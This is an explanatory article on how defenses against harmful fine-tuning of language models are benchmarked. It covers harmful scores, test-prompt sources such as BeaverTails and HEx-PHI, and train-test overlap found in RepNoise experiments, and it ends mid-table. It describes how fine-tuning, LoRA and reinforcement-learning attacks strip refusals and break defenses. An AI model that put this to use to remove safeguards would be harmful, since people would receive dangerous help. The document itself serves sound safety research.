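# In-distribution harmful test prompts in benchmarks of defenses against harmful fine-tuning

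## How a harmful score is computed and where its prompts come from

Before releasing a large language model, developers usually train it to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or abuse. Fine-tuning, the ordinary way of adapting such a model to a new job with a fairly small set of examples, can undo that training. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and since 2023 researchers have proposed dozens of defenses meant to preserve the refusals. They compare these defenses mostly by the harmful score, which is the share of the model's answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier or another language model marks as unsafe after the attack. In many of these comparisons, the test prompts come from the same dataset as the attacker's examples, and often the defender's examples do too. Researchers disagree about how much one can then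 infer from a low score about other kinds of harm.

### Two routes to the weights

An attacker must be able to change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and usually does so in one of two ways. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example conversations, the company trains its model on them, and the customer can query the result without holding the weights. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can train the model on any data.

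In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's paid interface, for under $0.20. The model became willing to follow nearly any harmful instruction. Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published, lost most of its safety training after fine-tuning on 100 or fewer examples. Both models also answered harmful requests that were not in the training set, so they had not merely memorized the examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safety training, though less, so a customer can cause the problem without intending to.

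A defender has more control when running a fine-tuning service than after publishing a model's weights. A service provider sees the uploaded data, chooses the training settings and can repair the model afterwards. It can also filter uploads, but some harmful data gets through. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested one moderation classifier, which missed 7.71% of harmful examples. Once the weights are public, the defender has only the protection added before release, and the attacker chooses all the training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call the service case "black box" and the open-weight case "white box". Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defending published weights,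 and their group's own setups imitate the service by mixing a small number of harmful examples into otherwise useful data.

### From attack to score

Papers on defenses follow roughly the same procedure, whatever name they give to the result.

1. The defender builds the defense. Typically this takes harmful prompts paired with refusals, and some defenses also need harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, so as to rehearse the attack in advance. (Defenses that act during or after the customer's fine-tuning do their work later.)
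2. The experimenter plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model on *n* examples. A fraction *p* of them are harmful, and the rest come from an ordinary task such as labeling film reviews as positive or negative. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000 there are 100 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones. Setting *p* = 1 gives a purely harmful training set.
3. The experimenter puts *m* harmful test prompts to the resulting model and collects an answer to each.
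4. A scorer labels every answer safe or unsafe.

The harmful score is then a plain percentage:

harmful score = 100 × (number of answers marked unsafe) / *m*

A lower harmful score is better for the defender, but a model that could no longer learn anything from fine-tuning would also score low. No customer would pay for such a model, so papers usually report accuracy on the ordinary task alongside the harmful score.

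Scoring methods vary. Some groups count the answers that a moderation classifier flags. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 against the usage policies of OpenAI or Meta, and they report both the average grade and the share of answers graded 5. Others search the answer for stock refusal phrases, and some average a classifier's output between 0 and 1 instead of counting labels. A score from one method is therefore a poor guide to the score another would give, even if neither scorer made mistakes.

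### Three sets that can match or differ

The procedure uses harmful text in three places: the defense data, the attack data and the test prompts. Huang and colleagues hold that the samples in the three "should be different in order to guarantee fair evaluation", and that a defense is meaningless if the defender already has the attacker's data. This is a sensible minimum, but different samples can still come from one source. If someone shuffles a single dataset and splits it into three, the test prompts are held out, meaning that no training run has used them. They still resemble the training prompts in topic, wording, length and harm category, because the same process produced them all. The test prompts are therefore in-distribution with respect to both the attack data and the defense data.

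"Out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous. A paper may use it to mean that the attacker trained on a type of harm missing from the defense data, or that the defense data covered the attack and only the test prompts came from elsewhere. The first case tests whether the defense can block the learning of harms it wasn't trained on. The second tests whether the model's remaining refusals extend to other questions. A defense could pass either test and fail the other.

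Rosati and colleagues say a defense built with only one subset of harmful data, D, generalizes if the defended model resists fine-tuning on another subset, D′, that shares no samples with D. This is *in-domain generalization* when D and D′ come from the same domain, such as two separate samples of toxic text. It is *cross-domain generalization* when they come from different domains, as when the defender uses toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers. For a case in between, they suggest building the defense with BeaverTails, a large dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, but leaving out one harm category, such as animal abuse, to use for the attack. They consider it an open question how much cross-domain protection is realistic to expect.

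These definitions do not mention test prompts separately. The authors' condition for resistance does, however, measure harmfulness with respect to the attacker's dataset, so the natural reading is that the test follows the attack. With two sources, A and B, the main combinations look like this:

| Defense data | Attack data | Test prompts | What a low harmful score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
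| A | A | A | The defense holds against fresh samples of the harm that the defender used to build it (in-domain generalization) |
| A | B | B | The defense holds against harm that was absent from the defense data (cross-domain generalization) |
| A | A | B | After a familiar attack, the model also refuses unfamiliar requests |

A low score for the combination A, A, B may mean that the defense worked, or that training on A has little effect on the model's behavior on B even without a defense. To tell which, an experimenter has to attack an undefended model in the same way and test it on the same prompts from B.

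### One dataset in every role: Booster and Vaccine

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, provide a clear example of the A, A, A arrangement. Booster is a defense that the provider applies once, during safety training, before any customer arrives. It chooses the weights *w* that minimize

f(w) + λ · [ h(w) − h( w − α · ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖ ) ]

Here *f* is the model's loss on harmful prompts with refusals, so a small *f* means that the model has learned to refuse. *h* is its loss on harmful prompts with harmful answers, so a small *h* means that the model is likely to give harmful answers. The expression inside the last *h* is the model after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, of size α. The square bracket therefore measures how much that step would help an attacker, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes it. A small bracket means that the model learns harmful answers slowly.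 The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1. The whole bracket depends on the harmful examples the defender uses to compute *h*, so the source of the defense data matters a great deal for this kind of method.

In Booster's experiments, that source is BeaverTails, in a version that Rosati and coworkers prepared for an earlier defense, RepNoise. Huang and colleagues sampled 5,000 items for the refusal training and another 5,000 harmful items for the simulated attack. For the real attack, they mixed unsafe BeaverTails examples into SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, at the default *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000. They describe the defender's harmful items as "in the same distribution" as the attacker's, though not the same items. The test prompts are 1,000 instructions from the BeaverTails test set. The scorer is the moderation model that the creators of BeaverTails trained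 on their own data.

After the attack, the undefended model, a Llama-2 7B with only ordinary refusal training, gave unsafe answers to 337 of the 1,000 prompts, a harmful score of 33.7. The model defended with Booster gave 83, a score of 8.3. Accuracy on the film reviews was about 93% in both cases. Doubling the harmful fraction to *p* = 0.2 raised the scores to 61.7 without Booster and 25.5 with it. With no harmful examples, both models stayed below 2. The harmless examples also matter. With 700 examples and AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, in place of the film reviews, the gap shrank, with scores of 40.7 without Booster and 36.7 with it.

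These results are fairly strong evidence of in-domain generalization. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples available to the defender, the kind of sample-efficiency test that Rosati and colleagues recommend for the in-domain case. The harmful score was 54.0 with 20 examples and 5.1 with 50, so 50 BeaverTails examples are apparently enough to prepare a model for an attack that uses other BeaverTails examples. With all 5,000 examples, the score was 4.0 in this comparison but 8.3 in the main results, so differences of a few points between defenses deserve little weight. The experiment cannot show how far the sample efficiency depends on the shared source, because the source never changes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the shared source's role when they report that training an undefended model on harmful examples also lowers its loss on unseen harmful examples. They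 call this expected because the two sets share a distribution.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tested *Vaccine*, an earlier defense from the same group, in the same way but with fewer test prompts. Vaccine trains a model to keep giving safe answers while its internal representations are disturbed, in the hope that later fine-tuning will disturb its behavior less. The paper also mixed unsafe BeaverTails data into the film reviews, with *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, and sampled 500 test instructions from BeaverTails. The harmful score was 48.2 with Vaccine and 55.2 with ordinary refusal training.

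The undefended model has a harmful score of 55.2 in the Vaccine paper and 33.7 in the Booster paper, although both use the same base model, film-review task, *p*, *n* and source of test prompts. In Booster's rerun of Vaccine in its own setup, Vaccine scored 28.3. Without any harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the undefended model scored 48.6 in the Vaccine paper and 1.3 in the Booster paper, so most of the score in the Vaccine experiments did not come from the harmful examples. A plausible cause is the safety training, for which the Vaccine experiments used BeaverTails' own safe answers and the Booster experiments used the version prepared for RepNoise, though the training settings also differ. A harmful score describes a model's state after an attack, so measuring the damage from the attack requires subtracting the same model's score after harmless fine-tuning.

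The number of prompts limits the precision of a harmful score. Assuming that the test prompts are random draws from BeaverTails and that the two models' answers are independent, Vaccine's advantage of 7 points on 500 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, and Booster's advantage of 25 points on 1,000 prompts has a margin of about 3. These margins cover only the variation from sampling prompts within BeaverTails, not the variation between training runs. Drawing another 10,000 prompts from the same dataset would shrink the margins but would not make the result more informative about other sources of harm.

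### How the prompt sets were made

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from more than 28,000 "red-team" prompts, which are questions written to provoke a model into unsafe answers. The main source was a set of conversations that Deep Ganguli and others at the AI company Anthropic had collected and published. Ji and colleagues took the opening question of each conversation and added context where it was too terse to stand alone. The resulting prompts averaged about 14 words. For the smaller of two releases, Alpaca-7B, an early open model with weak safety training, wrote several answers to each question. A team of more than 70 crowdworkers then judged each question together with its answer and marked the pair unsafe if it posed a risk in any of 14 harm categories, which include privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm, child abuse, animal abuse and terrorism. The categories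 overlap, and a pair can carry several labels.

The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labeled entries but only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because several workers labeled each pair. These pairs use 16,851 distinct prompts, so each prompt appears in about 20 entries on average. Splitting the entries at random without grouping them by prompt will therefore put the same questions in both the training and test sets. The smaller release has 30,207 pairs and 7,774 prompts. In both releases, somewhat more than half of the pairs are labeled unsafe.

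*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to study jailbreaks, in which the attacker manipulates the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The paper's attack appends a computed string of characters to a request that a safety-trained model would normally refuse. AdvBench has two parts. The first consists of 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly. The second consists of 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, and the attacker succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. The instructions, rather than the strings, can serve as test prompts after fine-tuning. Both parts cover profanity, graphic depictions, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal suggestions. The requests are blatant enough that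 GPT-3.5, without a jailbreak, complied with only 1.8% of the 388 it was tested on.

HEx-PHI came out of research on fine-tuning itself. Qi and colleagues based it on the uses prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's policies, so that it would reflect what companies actually forbid. It covers 11 areas, including malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and tailored financial advice, with 30 instructions for each, 330 in all. The team left out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions because the models of the time mostly complied with such requests even before any attack. They found some of the instructions by manually searching the Anthropic conversations, and added phrases so that a compliant model would produce harmful material in its first reply. Others come from AdvBench, and several language models, including a GPT-3.5 that the team had already jailbroken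 by fine-tuning, wrote the rest.

It is unclear whether HEx-PHI still has 330 prompts. The team at first shared the set only with selected researchers on request. *LLM Safety*, a public list by keyan96 on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists HEx-PHI with an update on August 19, 2024, ten months after the paper. Wizwand, a site that gathers benchmark results, lists one attack tested on 300 HEx-PHI questions and another on 150. Removing one area of 30 prompts would leave 300, but the 300 could equally be a sample that one team chose. The figure of 330 is certain only for the original version, and two HEx-PHI scores may be based on different prompts.

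Test prompts from a different dataset can still share a source with the attack data. BeaverTails and HEx-PHI both draw on the Anthropic conversations, and HEx-PHI also draws on AdvBench. A researcher who attacks with BeaverTails and tests on HEx-PHI changes the selection of topics, the phrasing, and the proportion of each kind of harm, but some of the test prompts will come from the same pool of conversations as the attack data. Qi and colleagues evidently saw a version of this problem in 2023, because they checked that the conversations they put into the test did not overlap with those in their own attack data. They checked for repeated items, which are easier to rule out than similarities between prompts from the same source.

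### The BeaverTails setup in 2026

BeaverTails has become more common in this research over time. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists 38 defenses, the latest from February 2026, and the harmful dataset each one used. Sixteen of them used BeaverTails. That is 10 of the 31 defenses that first appeared before 2025 and 6 of the 7 since then. The one recent defense that didn't use it filters dangerous material out of a model's original training text, and its developers tested it with questions about hazardous biology.

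The count is good evidence that BeaverTails supplies the harmful training examples in most recent work. It is weaker evidence about the test prompts, because the table gives a single entry for harmful data and doesn't separate the attacker's training data from the experimenter's test prompts. The survey also describes the table as selective, and four of the 16 BeaverTails defenses (Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote) come from the group that wrote the survey.

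Convenience probably explains much of this. BeaverTails contains harmful prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, so it can supply data for refusal training, a simulated attack and a real attack. HEx-PHI contains only prompts, and according to the survey, AdvBench has harmful answers but no safe ones. Cost also favors BeaverTails. Of the four benchmarks that the survey recommends for harmful scores, AdvBench and the BeaverTails moderation model are free to use, while DecodingTrust and HarmBench are not. A group that has downloaded BeaverTails to build a defense already has everything else it needs to measure the harmful score.

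*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, autumn 2026) keeps the training data the same but changes the test prompts. The paper merges Vaccine and Booster into one defense. It takes 5,000 refusal examples, 1,000 harmful examples for the defense and 500 for the attack from BeaverTails, and it attacks with *p* = 1. It then asks every model the same ten questions, which it prints in full, on subjects such as hacking, stalking, fraud and homemade weapons. These questions are not sampled from the BeaverTails test set, but their subjects all have close counterparts among its 14 categories, so they test familiar kinds of harm.

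With only ten questions, the results are also imprecise. After the attack, the combined defense refused 20% of them in one run and 40% in a second, while a version with Booster alone refused 50%. Akram and colleagues say the difference between the defenses is not statistically significant, and they had no undefended model for comparison. The 1,000 instructions in Booster's test all come from BeaverTails, which limits the test, but they measure harmfulness on that kind of prompt far more precisely.

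## The main views on which prompts a defense should face

Researchers who build defenses disagree about whether a precise score on familiar prompts is more useful than a rough one on unfamiliar prompts, and about what a defense should have to withstand to be called effective. Five positions recur in the literature. Few authors argue for theirs at length. Most state it in a sentence or two while describing an experiment, so readers have to infer the reasons from the rest of the paper.

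### Held-out prompts from one distribution are a fair test

The argument for testing on BeaverTails after an attack with BeaverTails is that a defense has the most harm to prevent on prompts like the attacker's own. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues expected a model that fits harmful examples to extend that behavior to unseen harmful data from the same distribution. If they are right, the attack does the most damage on such prompts.

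There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, a defense for fine-tuning services, analyze how one training step affects the loss on an example outside the training batch. In simplified form, a step of size η on a training example changes the loss on a test example by roughly

Δℓ(test) ≈ −η · ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(train)

Each gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in weight space that raises that example's loss fastest. Learning the training example also lowers the loss on the test example if the two gradients point in similar directions, and hardly changes it if they are nearly perpendicular. Nguyen and colleagues use this to explain why harmless training data, which is unlike harmful requests, should leave a model's refusals mostly intact. Applied to harmful training data, the same approximation implies that an attack with BeaverTails should weaken refusals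 most on requests that resemble BeaverTails. Resemblance here means similar gradients, however, so it could be high between examples from different datasets and low between examples from the same one.

A shared distribution also helps to isolate the defense's effect. The undefended model normally scores high on prompts from the attacker's source, so the experimenter can attribute a lower score to the defense rather than to an attack that didn't generalize to those prompts.

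Keeping the same test also makes defenses easier to compare. Huang and colleagues ran Booster, ordinary refusal training and three earlier defenses on the same data, with metrics from their previous papers. Nguyen and colleagues kept Booster's three base models, four ordinary tasks and scorer. Readers can follow a line of work like this more easily than a series of papers that each use a new test. But this mostly helps comparisons within a paper. As the gap between the Booster and Vaccine baselines showed, researchers still have to rerun each other's defenses to compare them fairly.

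The last argument is that a defense that fails under these conditions will fail anywhere. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RepNoise, uses the same samples to build the defense and then to attack it in its main experiments, and calls this the "best-case defence scenario". A defense that fails with this advantage will probably fail without it, so testing on in-distribution prompts is an easy way to rule out weak defenses. There could be exceptions, since an attacker whose data is unfamiliar to the defense may also have worse data, but the presumption is sensible. However, success in the best case is only weak evidence that a defense will work in harder ones.

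These arguments conflict slightly. Drawing the attack data, defense data and test prompts from the same distribution helps the attacker, because the attack data resembles the test prompts, but it also helps the defender, because the defense data resembles the attack data. An experiment has to vary the source of the data to show which advantage is larger.

Huang and colleagues know that other researchers have broken defenses of the same type as Booster. They call these failures "corner attack cases" and argue that work on such defenses should continue, even though a provider who acts only before fine-tuning may face attacks that are hard to predict. Their argument is more persuasive when the threat is a customer who uploads some bad data by accident than when it is an attacker who looks for corner cases.

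### One source is acceptable if the splits are separate

Nguyen and colleagues accept BeaverTails as the source of all the harmful data, but they object to the overlap in prompts between the defense data, the attack data and the test set in earlier experiments, including Booster's. They therefore drew three splits from BeaverTails with no prompts in common, "to ensure a fair evaluation".

What overlap does to a score depends on which two sets share prompts:

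- If the attack data and the test prompts overlap, the attacked model can repeat answers that it memorized. The score then exaggerates how far the harmful behavior has spread.
- Overlap between the defense data and the test prompts has the opposite effect, because the model has practiced refusing those exact questions.
- If the defense data and the attack data overlap, the defender has rehearsed part of the real attack, which no actual defender could count on.

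The undefended baseline usually learns its refusals from the same data as the defended model, so overlap between that data and the test prompts can lower both scores. The net effect on the gap between the scores is hard to guess, so we can't conclude that overlap always makes the defense look better.

Nobody in this literature defends overlapping splits, and Huang and colleagues also want the three sets to differ. The dispute is about whether earlier experiments met this shared standard, which anyone with the files can settle by comparing lists of prompts. Separate splits restore the ordinary meaning of "unseen", but a check for exact repeats would still miss paraphrases of training questions and other questions on the same topics.

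### A defense must face harm that it was not built on

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* bases its generalization condition on the premise that a defender is very unlikely to have the attacker's samples. This premise alone justifies only separate splits. Requiring a defense to also resist attacks with a different kind of harm depends on the further premise that the defender lacks even the attacker's *distribution*. Rosati and colleagues provide this premise when they discuss RepNoise's limitations. They think defenders are unlikely to have samples that overlap much in distribution with the attacker's, and they say this limits their method's effectiveness.

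This is plausible because a developer who publishes a model's weights has to finish the defense before the attacker chooses any training data. An attacker who wants help with phishing will collect examples of phishing, while researchers work with harmful data that they can safely share. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reports that the main datasets with validated measures of harm contain either harmful questions with answers or toxic text. Data on other harms, such as fraud, is harder to find, and building it could help real attackers. The paper's suggestions include keeping new datasets private, licensing them strictly, and inventing harmless toy domains that stand in for harm. Attackers don't share these concerns, so there is little reason to expect their data to look like BeaverTails.

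An attacker who wants a generally compliant model may well use familiar data such as BeaverTails, which is free to download. The claim that real attackers seldom use such data rests mostly on plausibility, not on evidence about their habits.

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position by considering a different attack. Its attacker uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each harmful question, a second model rates how harmful each answer is, and training favors the highly rated answers. The attacker needs harmful questions but no harmful answers, which should make attacks in a new domain easier, at least where the rating model can recognize a harmful answer.

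TokenBuncher works by making the model nearly certain of its (safe) response to harmful questions, so that it produces few alternatives for the attacker to reward. The defender trains this behavior on a set of harmful questions. Feng and colleagues write the distribution of those questions as Q_aux and the distribution of the attacker's questions as Q_adv, and assume that

Q_aux ≈ Q_adv, but Q_aux ≠ Q_adv

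The defender knows roughly what the attacker will ask about but cannot match the questions exactly. A simpler version of the defense did not carry over well enough from one set of questions to the other, and Feng and colleagues concluded that an effective defense needs "broad generalization".

They also decline to use what they call the "fully in-distribution" BeaverTails test set. They test instead on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of 400 and 313 harmful requests from other research groups, in order to reduce the risk of overfitting in the evaluation. This is a different remedy from the one in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, where the attacker's data changes. In the main TokenBuncher comparison of attacks, the attacker still trains on 4,000 BeaverTails questions, and only the test prompts come from elsewhere. BeaverTails also remains in less visible roles.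 The model that rates answers during the attack comes from the RepNoise work, where Rosati and colleagues trained it on BeaverTails, and one of the two scorers is the BeaverTails moderation model. (The other is a general-purpose language model, Llama-3.1-70B.)

### Defenders should cover the domains they care about

Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise, built with BeaverTails, did not stop attacks with toxic text or with HEx-PHI questions. They consider this neither surprising nor a major limitation, because poor performance outside the training domain is "an expected limitation of current neural methods". They say defenders must therefore collect data comprehensively from every domain in which they want to prevent harmful training.

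The way RepNoise works makes this reply easier to understand. Its training minimizes

ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The first term is the model's loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's general abilities. ℓ_noise measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise, so minimizing it scrambles the information an attacker would want to recover. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises this loss, making those answers less likely. α and β set the weight of each term. The method's only information about harm comes from the harmful examples that the defender supplies for ℓ_noise and ℓ_ascent, so if none of them involve malware, it has no information about malware.

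This position has merit, even though it also excuses a bad result. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves the definition of harm to the defender, and companies already list the uses they prohibit. A company can gather examples of each prohibited use, build the defense with all of them, and test it on new prompts about each use. If the list is complete, in-distribution prompts are the right test. Rosati and colleagues could also point out that RepNoise stopped the HEx-PHI attack when they added HEx-PHI examples to the defense data.

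It is difficult to make a defense's training data complete. RepNoise needs both an unsafe and a safe answer to every harmful question, which Rosati and colleagues admit makes data collection more expensive and complex. Collecting data on the most dangerous subjects would itself be hazardous. Feng and colleagues doubt that adding data can ever cover enough, and expect the gains to become marginal once the attacker's data falls outside the enlarged set.

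A deeper problem is deciding what counts as a domain. Rosati and colleagues say the HEx-PHI questions are similar in nature to those in BeaverTails but differ in source and formatting and include some categories, such as malware, that BeaverTails lacks. If a shift that small leaves the defended domain, a list of subjects is not enough. The defender would also have to anticipate how attackers phrase and format their data, and it is hard to see where such a list would end. The same paper recommends that future work improve generalization, so it evidently offers broad data collection as advice for users of the current method, not as the goal of the field.

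### No fixed set of prompts supports a worst-case claim

All the positions so far assume that some choice of data would make the test adequate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this when the aim is to stop a determined attacker. It relies on a distinction from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with several of the same authors. Safety work has traditionally dealt with accidents, and security work with adversaries. Accidents happen with fairly stable frequencies, so an engineer can estimate how often to expect them from a large enough sample. Adversaries look for a weak point and exploit it repeatedly, so a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for someone who knows how to trigger it.

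To state the difference formally, let *A* be the set of possible attacks, *P(a)* the probability of attack *a*, and *H(a)* the harmful score after that attack.

average-case harm = Σ P(a) · H(a), summed over all a in *A*

worst-case harm = max H(a), over all a in *A*

Average-case safety concerns whether ordinary users might accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and worst-case security concerns whether *any* adversary can remove them. Testing ten attacks shows only how well the strongest of those ten works, and an untested attack could work better. Failed attacks therefore can't prove a worst-case claim, however many there are, though a single successful attack refutes it. A benchmark with a fixed attack dataset and a fixed list of test prompts covers very few of the possible attacks, and another dataset would add only a few more.

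An average over many attacks can hide the few that break a defense. TAR is a 2024 defense meant to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge. Its developers tested it against 28 "adversaries" and reported the mean result. Qi and colleagues observe that 20 of the 28 in the biology tests were ordinary fine-tuning on a single dataset with different settings. Two used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights, and those two largely broke the defense. If the two LoRA attacks always succeeded and the other 26 always failed, the mean success rate would be only about 7%, even though an attacker using LoRA would succeed every time.

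Qi and colleagues accept that a defense may withstand only some attacks, but they ask developers to state which ones and to claim no more than that. Their model is the burglary rating for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover explosives or longer attempts. A comparable statement for Booster would be that Llama-2 7B stays below a harmful score of 10 on BeaverTails prompts after 20 passes over 1,000 examples (900 film reviews and 100 unsafe BeaverTails items) at a learning rate of 0.00001.

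A limited claim can still be worth making. Qi and colleagues give the example of a defense that only reduces the chance that harmless fine-tuning will damage a model's refusals. Such a defense would help many customers even if every serious attacker could defeat it. The earlier framework paper similarly recommends judging safety measures separately against accidents and against adversaries, since a measure that fails against adversaries can still be useful against accidents.

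The security perspective offers some support even for prompts that look trivial. Qi and colleagues argue in the framework paper that the refusal mechanism is itself worth protecting, and that an attacker who breaks it has exposed a security failure whether or not the answer is useful. They are responding to critics of jailbreak research, who often say that a model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to help anyone. By that reasoning, a BeaverTails question about picking pockets is a legitimate test prompt, though a poor one for estimating the damage an attacked model could do.

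The risk in this approach is that developers will limit the threat model to attacks their defense survives. Qi and colleagues guard against this by requiring strong attacks within the stated limits, including adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defense. They also ask for repeated runs with different random seeds and several measures of safety. Like the advocates of a common BeaverTails test, they want standardized evaluations.

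### Which views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once each group says what it wants to conclude. A researcher can consistently use held-out BeaverTails prompts as a first test, insist on separate splits, and state the threat model as Qi and colleagues recommend. The first test works only if the splits are separate, and the stated threat model limits what the researcher may claim when a defense passes that test.

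The views conflict when someone treats a low score on in-distribution prompts as evidence of general protection. Huang and colleagues do not quite make this inference, but a paper that tests a defense with one harmful dataset and calls it effective against harmful fine-tuning encourages readers to make it. Anyone who accepts the generalization condition has to reject the inference, and so do Qi and colleagues, who would raise the same objection to a general claim based on HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

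The demand for generalization also conflicts with the advice to cover each domain, though less than it first appears. Both sides can agree that a defense failed on unfamiliar data and disagree only about whether to blame the defense or the defender's data collection. Blaming the data collection is reasonable for a company that serves fine-tuning requests and can update its model when a new kind of harm turns up. It is much less reasonable for published weights, because the developer cannot add domains to the defense after release.

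### Three questions that divide them

How much any of this matters in practice depends on three questions of fact.

1. **Are the test prompts really unseen?** If many of them also appear in the training data, some published scores do not even measure protection against fresh examples of familiar harm, and the case for BeaverTails as a fair test is in trouble on its own terms.
2. **Does protection carry over to unfamiliar attack data?** If it usually does, testing with one dataset is a harmless economy. If it usually doesn't, defenders must either find methods that generalize or collect data for every domain, and the dispute between those two programs becomes important.
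3. **Do scores carry over to other prompts and domains?** A defense might keep its low score, or at least its rank among other defenses, when an experimenter changes only the test prompts. It might also lose both, particularly in a domain that the attacker has chosen because the defender overlooked it.

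## Whether the held-out prompts were really unseen

Everyone in this debate agrees that the model should not have been trained on the test prompts. The best-documented failure here comes from the RepNoise experiments. Rosati and colleagues write that they always ran the tests after an attack on "unseen samples", and elsewhere they describe the prompts themselves as unseen. They disclosed that their main results used the same samples for the defense and the attack, so the claim covered only the test. Qi and colleagues examined the published code and data for their study of durable safeguards and found that 75.3% of the test set also appeared in the data for the defense and the attack. If that percentage applies to the 300-question test that Rosati and colleagues describe, the model had already trained on about 226 of the questions.

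### How a question ends up on both sides of a split

BeaverTails pairs many of its questions with several answers, so a random split of the entries puts some questions in both the training and test sets. The question-answer pairs in the test set may all be new even though most of the questions also appear in the training set. Only the question matters for a harmful score, because the experimenter discards the dataset's answer and has the model write its own.

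A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that a question has *k* answers and that each entry goes into the training data with probability *s*, independently of the others. If one of the entries lands in the test set, the chance that the training data contains the same question is

1 − (1 − s)^(k − 1)

With *s* = 0.9, the chance of overlap is 90% for a question with two answers and 99.9% for a question with four. A question with only one answer can't overlap. A test set that mixes single-answer and multiple-answer questions could easily reach an overlap of three quarters.

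Qi and colleagues list the repeated questions and the overlap as separate problems. They don't say that the repetition caused the overlap, but the numbers make that likely. Rosati and colleagues assembled 18,106 pairs of harmful questions and answers for use in both the defense and the attack. Even the larger release of BeaverTails has only 16,851 distinct prompts, so some questions must occur more than once. Qi and colleagues trace the data to the smaller release, which has 7,774 distinct prompts, so each question would occur more than twice on average.

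The same ambiguity affects an experiment meant to show that RepNoise works without the attacker's samples. Rosati and colleagues built the defense with 5,000 random samples and attacked with 5,000 others. At the highest of their three learning rates, the defended model scored 0.10 and the undefended model 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that it makes very little difference whether the defender has the attacker's samples. But if a "sample" here is a question with one answer, the defender may have had many of the attacker's questions, paired with different answers. If both sets came from the 18,106 pairs, the formula above gives a 48% chance that a question with three harmful answers that appeared in the attack data was also in the defense data.

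BeaverTails entries for the same answer can also disagree about whether it is safe, so Qi and colleagues argue that a majority vote should decide. The RepNoise code instead selected harmful examples by each entry's own label, so an answer that two workers marked safe and a third marked unsafe could still go into the harmful data. Some of the supposedly harmful examples in the defense, the attack and the test may therefore have been fairly harmless.

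### Rebuilding the attack and test sets

Qi and colleagues then made new attack and test sets that shared nothing with each other or with the data behind RepNoise. They did not retrain the defense. They used the model that Rosati and colleagues had released and changed the data around it:

1. They took the larger release of BeaverTails, including its test portion, and removed everything that also appeared in RepNoise's training data.
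2. From the rest, they kept the examples that a majority of labels marked unsafe.
3. Where several examples shared a question, they kept the one that a harmfulness classifier rated worst. This left 4,986 attack examples.
4. For the test they turned to BeaverTails-Evaluation, a separate list of 700 malicious questions with no repeats. After they removed anything found in the defense or attack data, 699 questions in 14 harm categories remained.

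The last step removed only one question, so the new test was separate mainly because it came from a different list. The third step removed duplicates by keeping the worst answer to each question, which probably made the attack data more harmful than a random sample, at least as measured by the classifier that also scored the results.

Qi and colleagues attacked the RepNoise model and the ordinary Llama-2 chat model with 1,000 of the new examples, and then with all 4,986. They found no significant difference between the two models after the attack.

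### Whether the overlap produced the original score

RepNoise had already failed on the old data, so the rebuilt data can't show that the defense had looked good only because the test questions were familiar.

The original attack code fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next word when the model answered, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores under those conditions. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The attack broke the defense more consistently when they replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. All these reruns used the original attack and test sets, which overlap.

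Rosati and colleagues had seen signs of this sensitivity. RepNoise withstood three passes over 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00008 with one random seed, but failed after a single pass at that rate with another. They left averages over seeds out of their main results for this reason and acknowledge the sensitivity as a limitation.

The results for RepNoise on BeaverTails fit into a small table:

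| How the attack was run | Original data, with overlap | Disjoint data |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, fixed order | 0.08 to 0.13, against 0.47 to 0.74 without the defense | No reported result |
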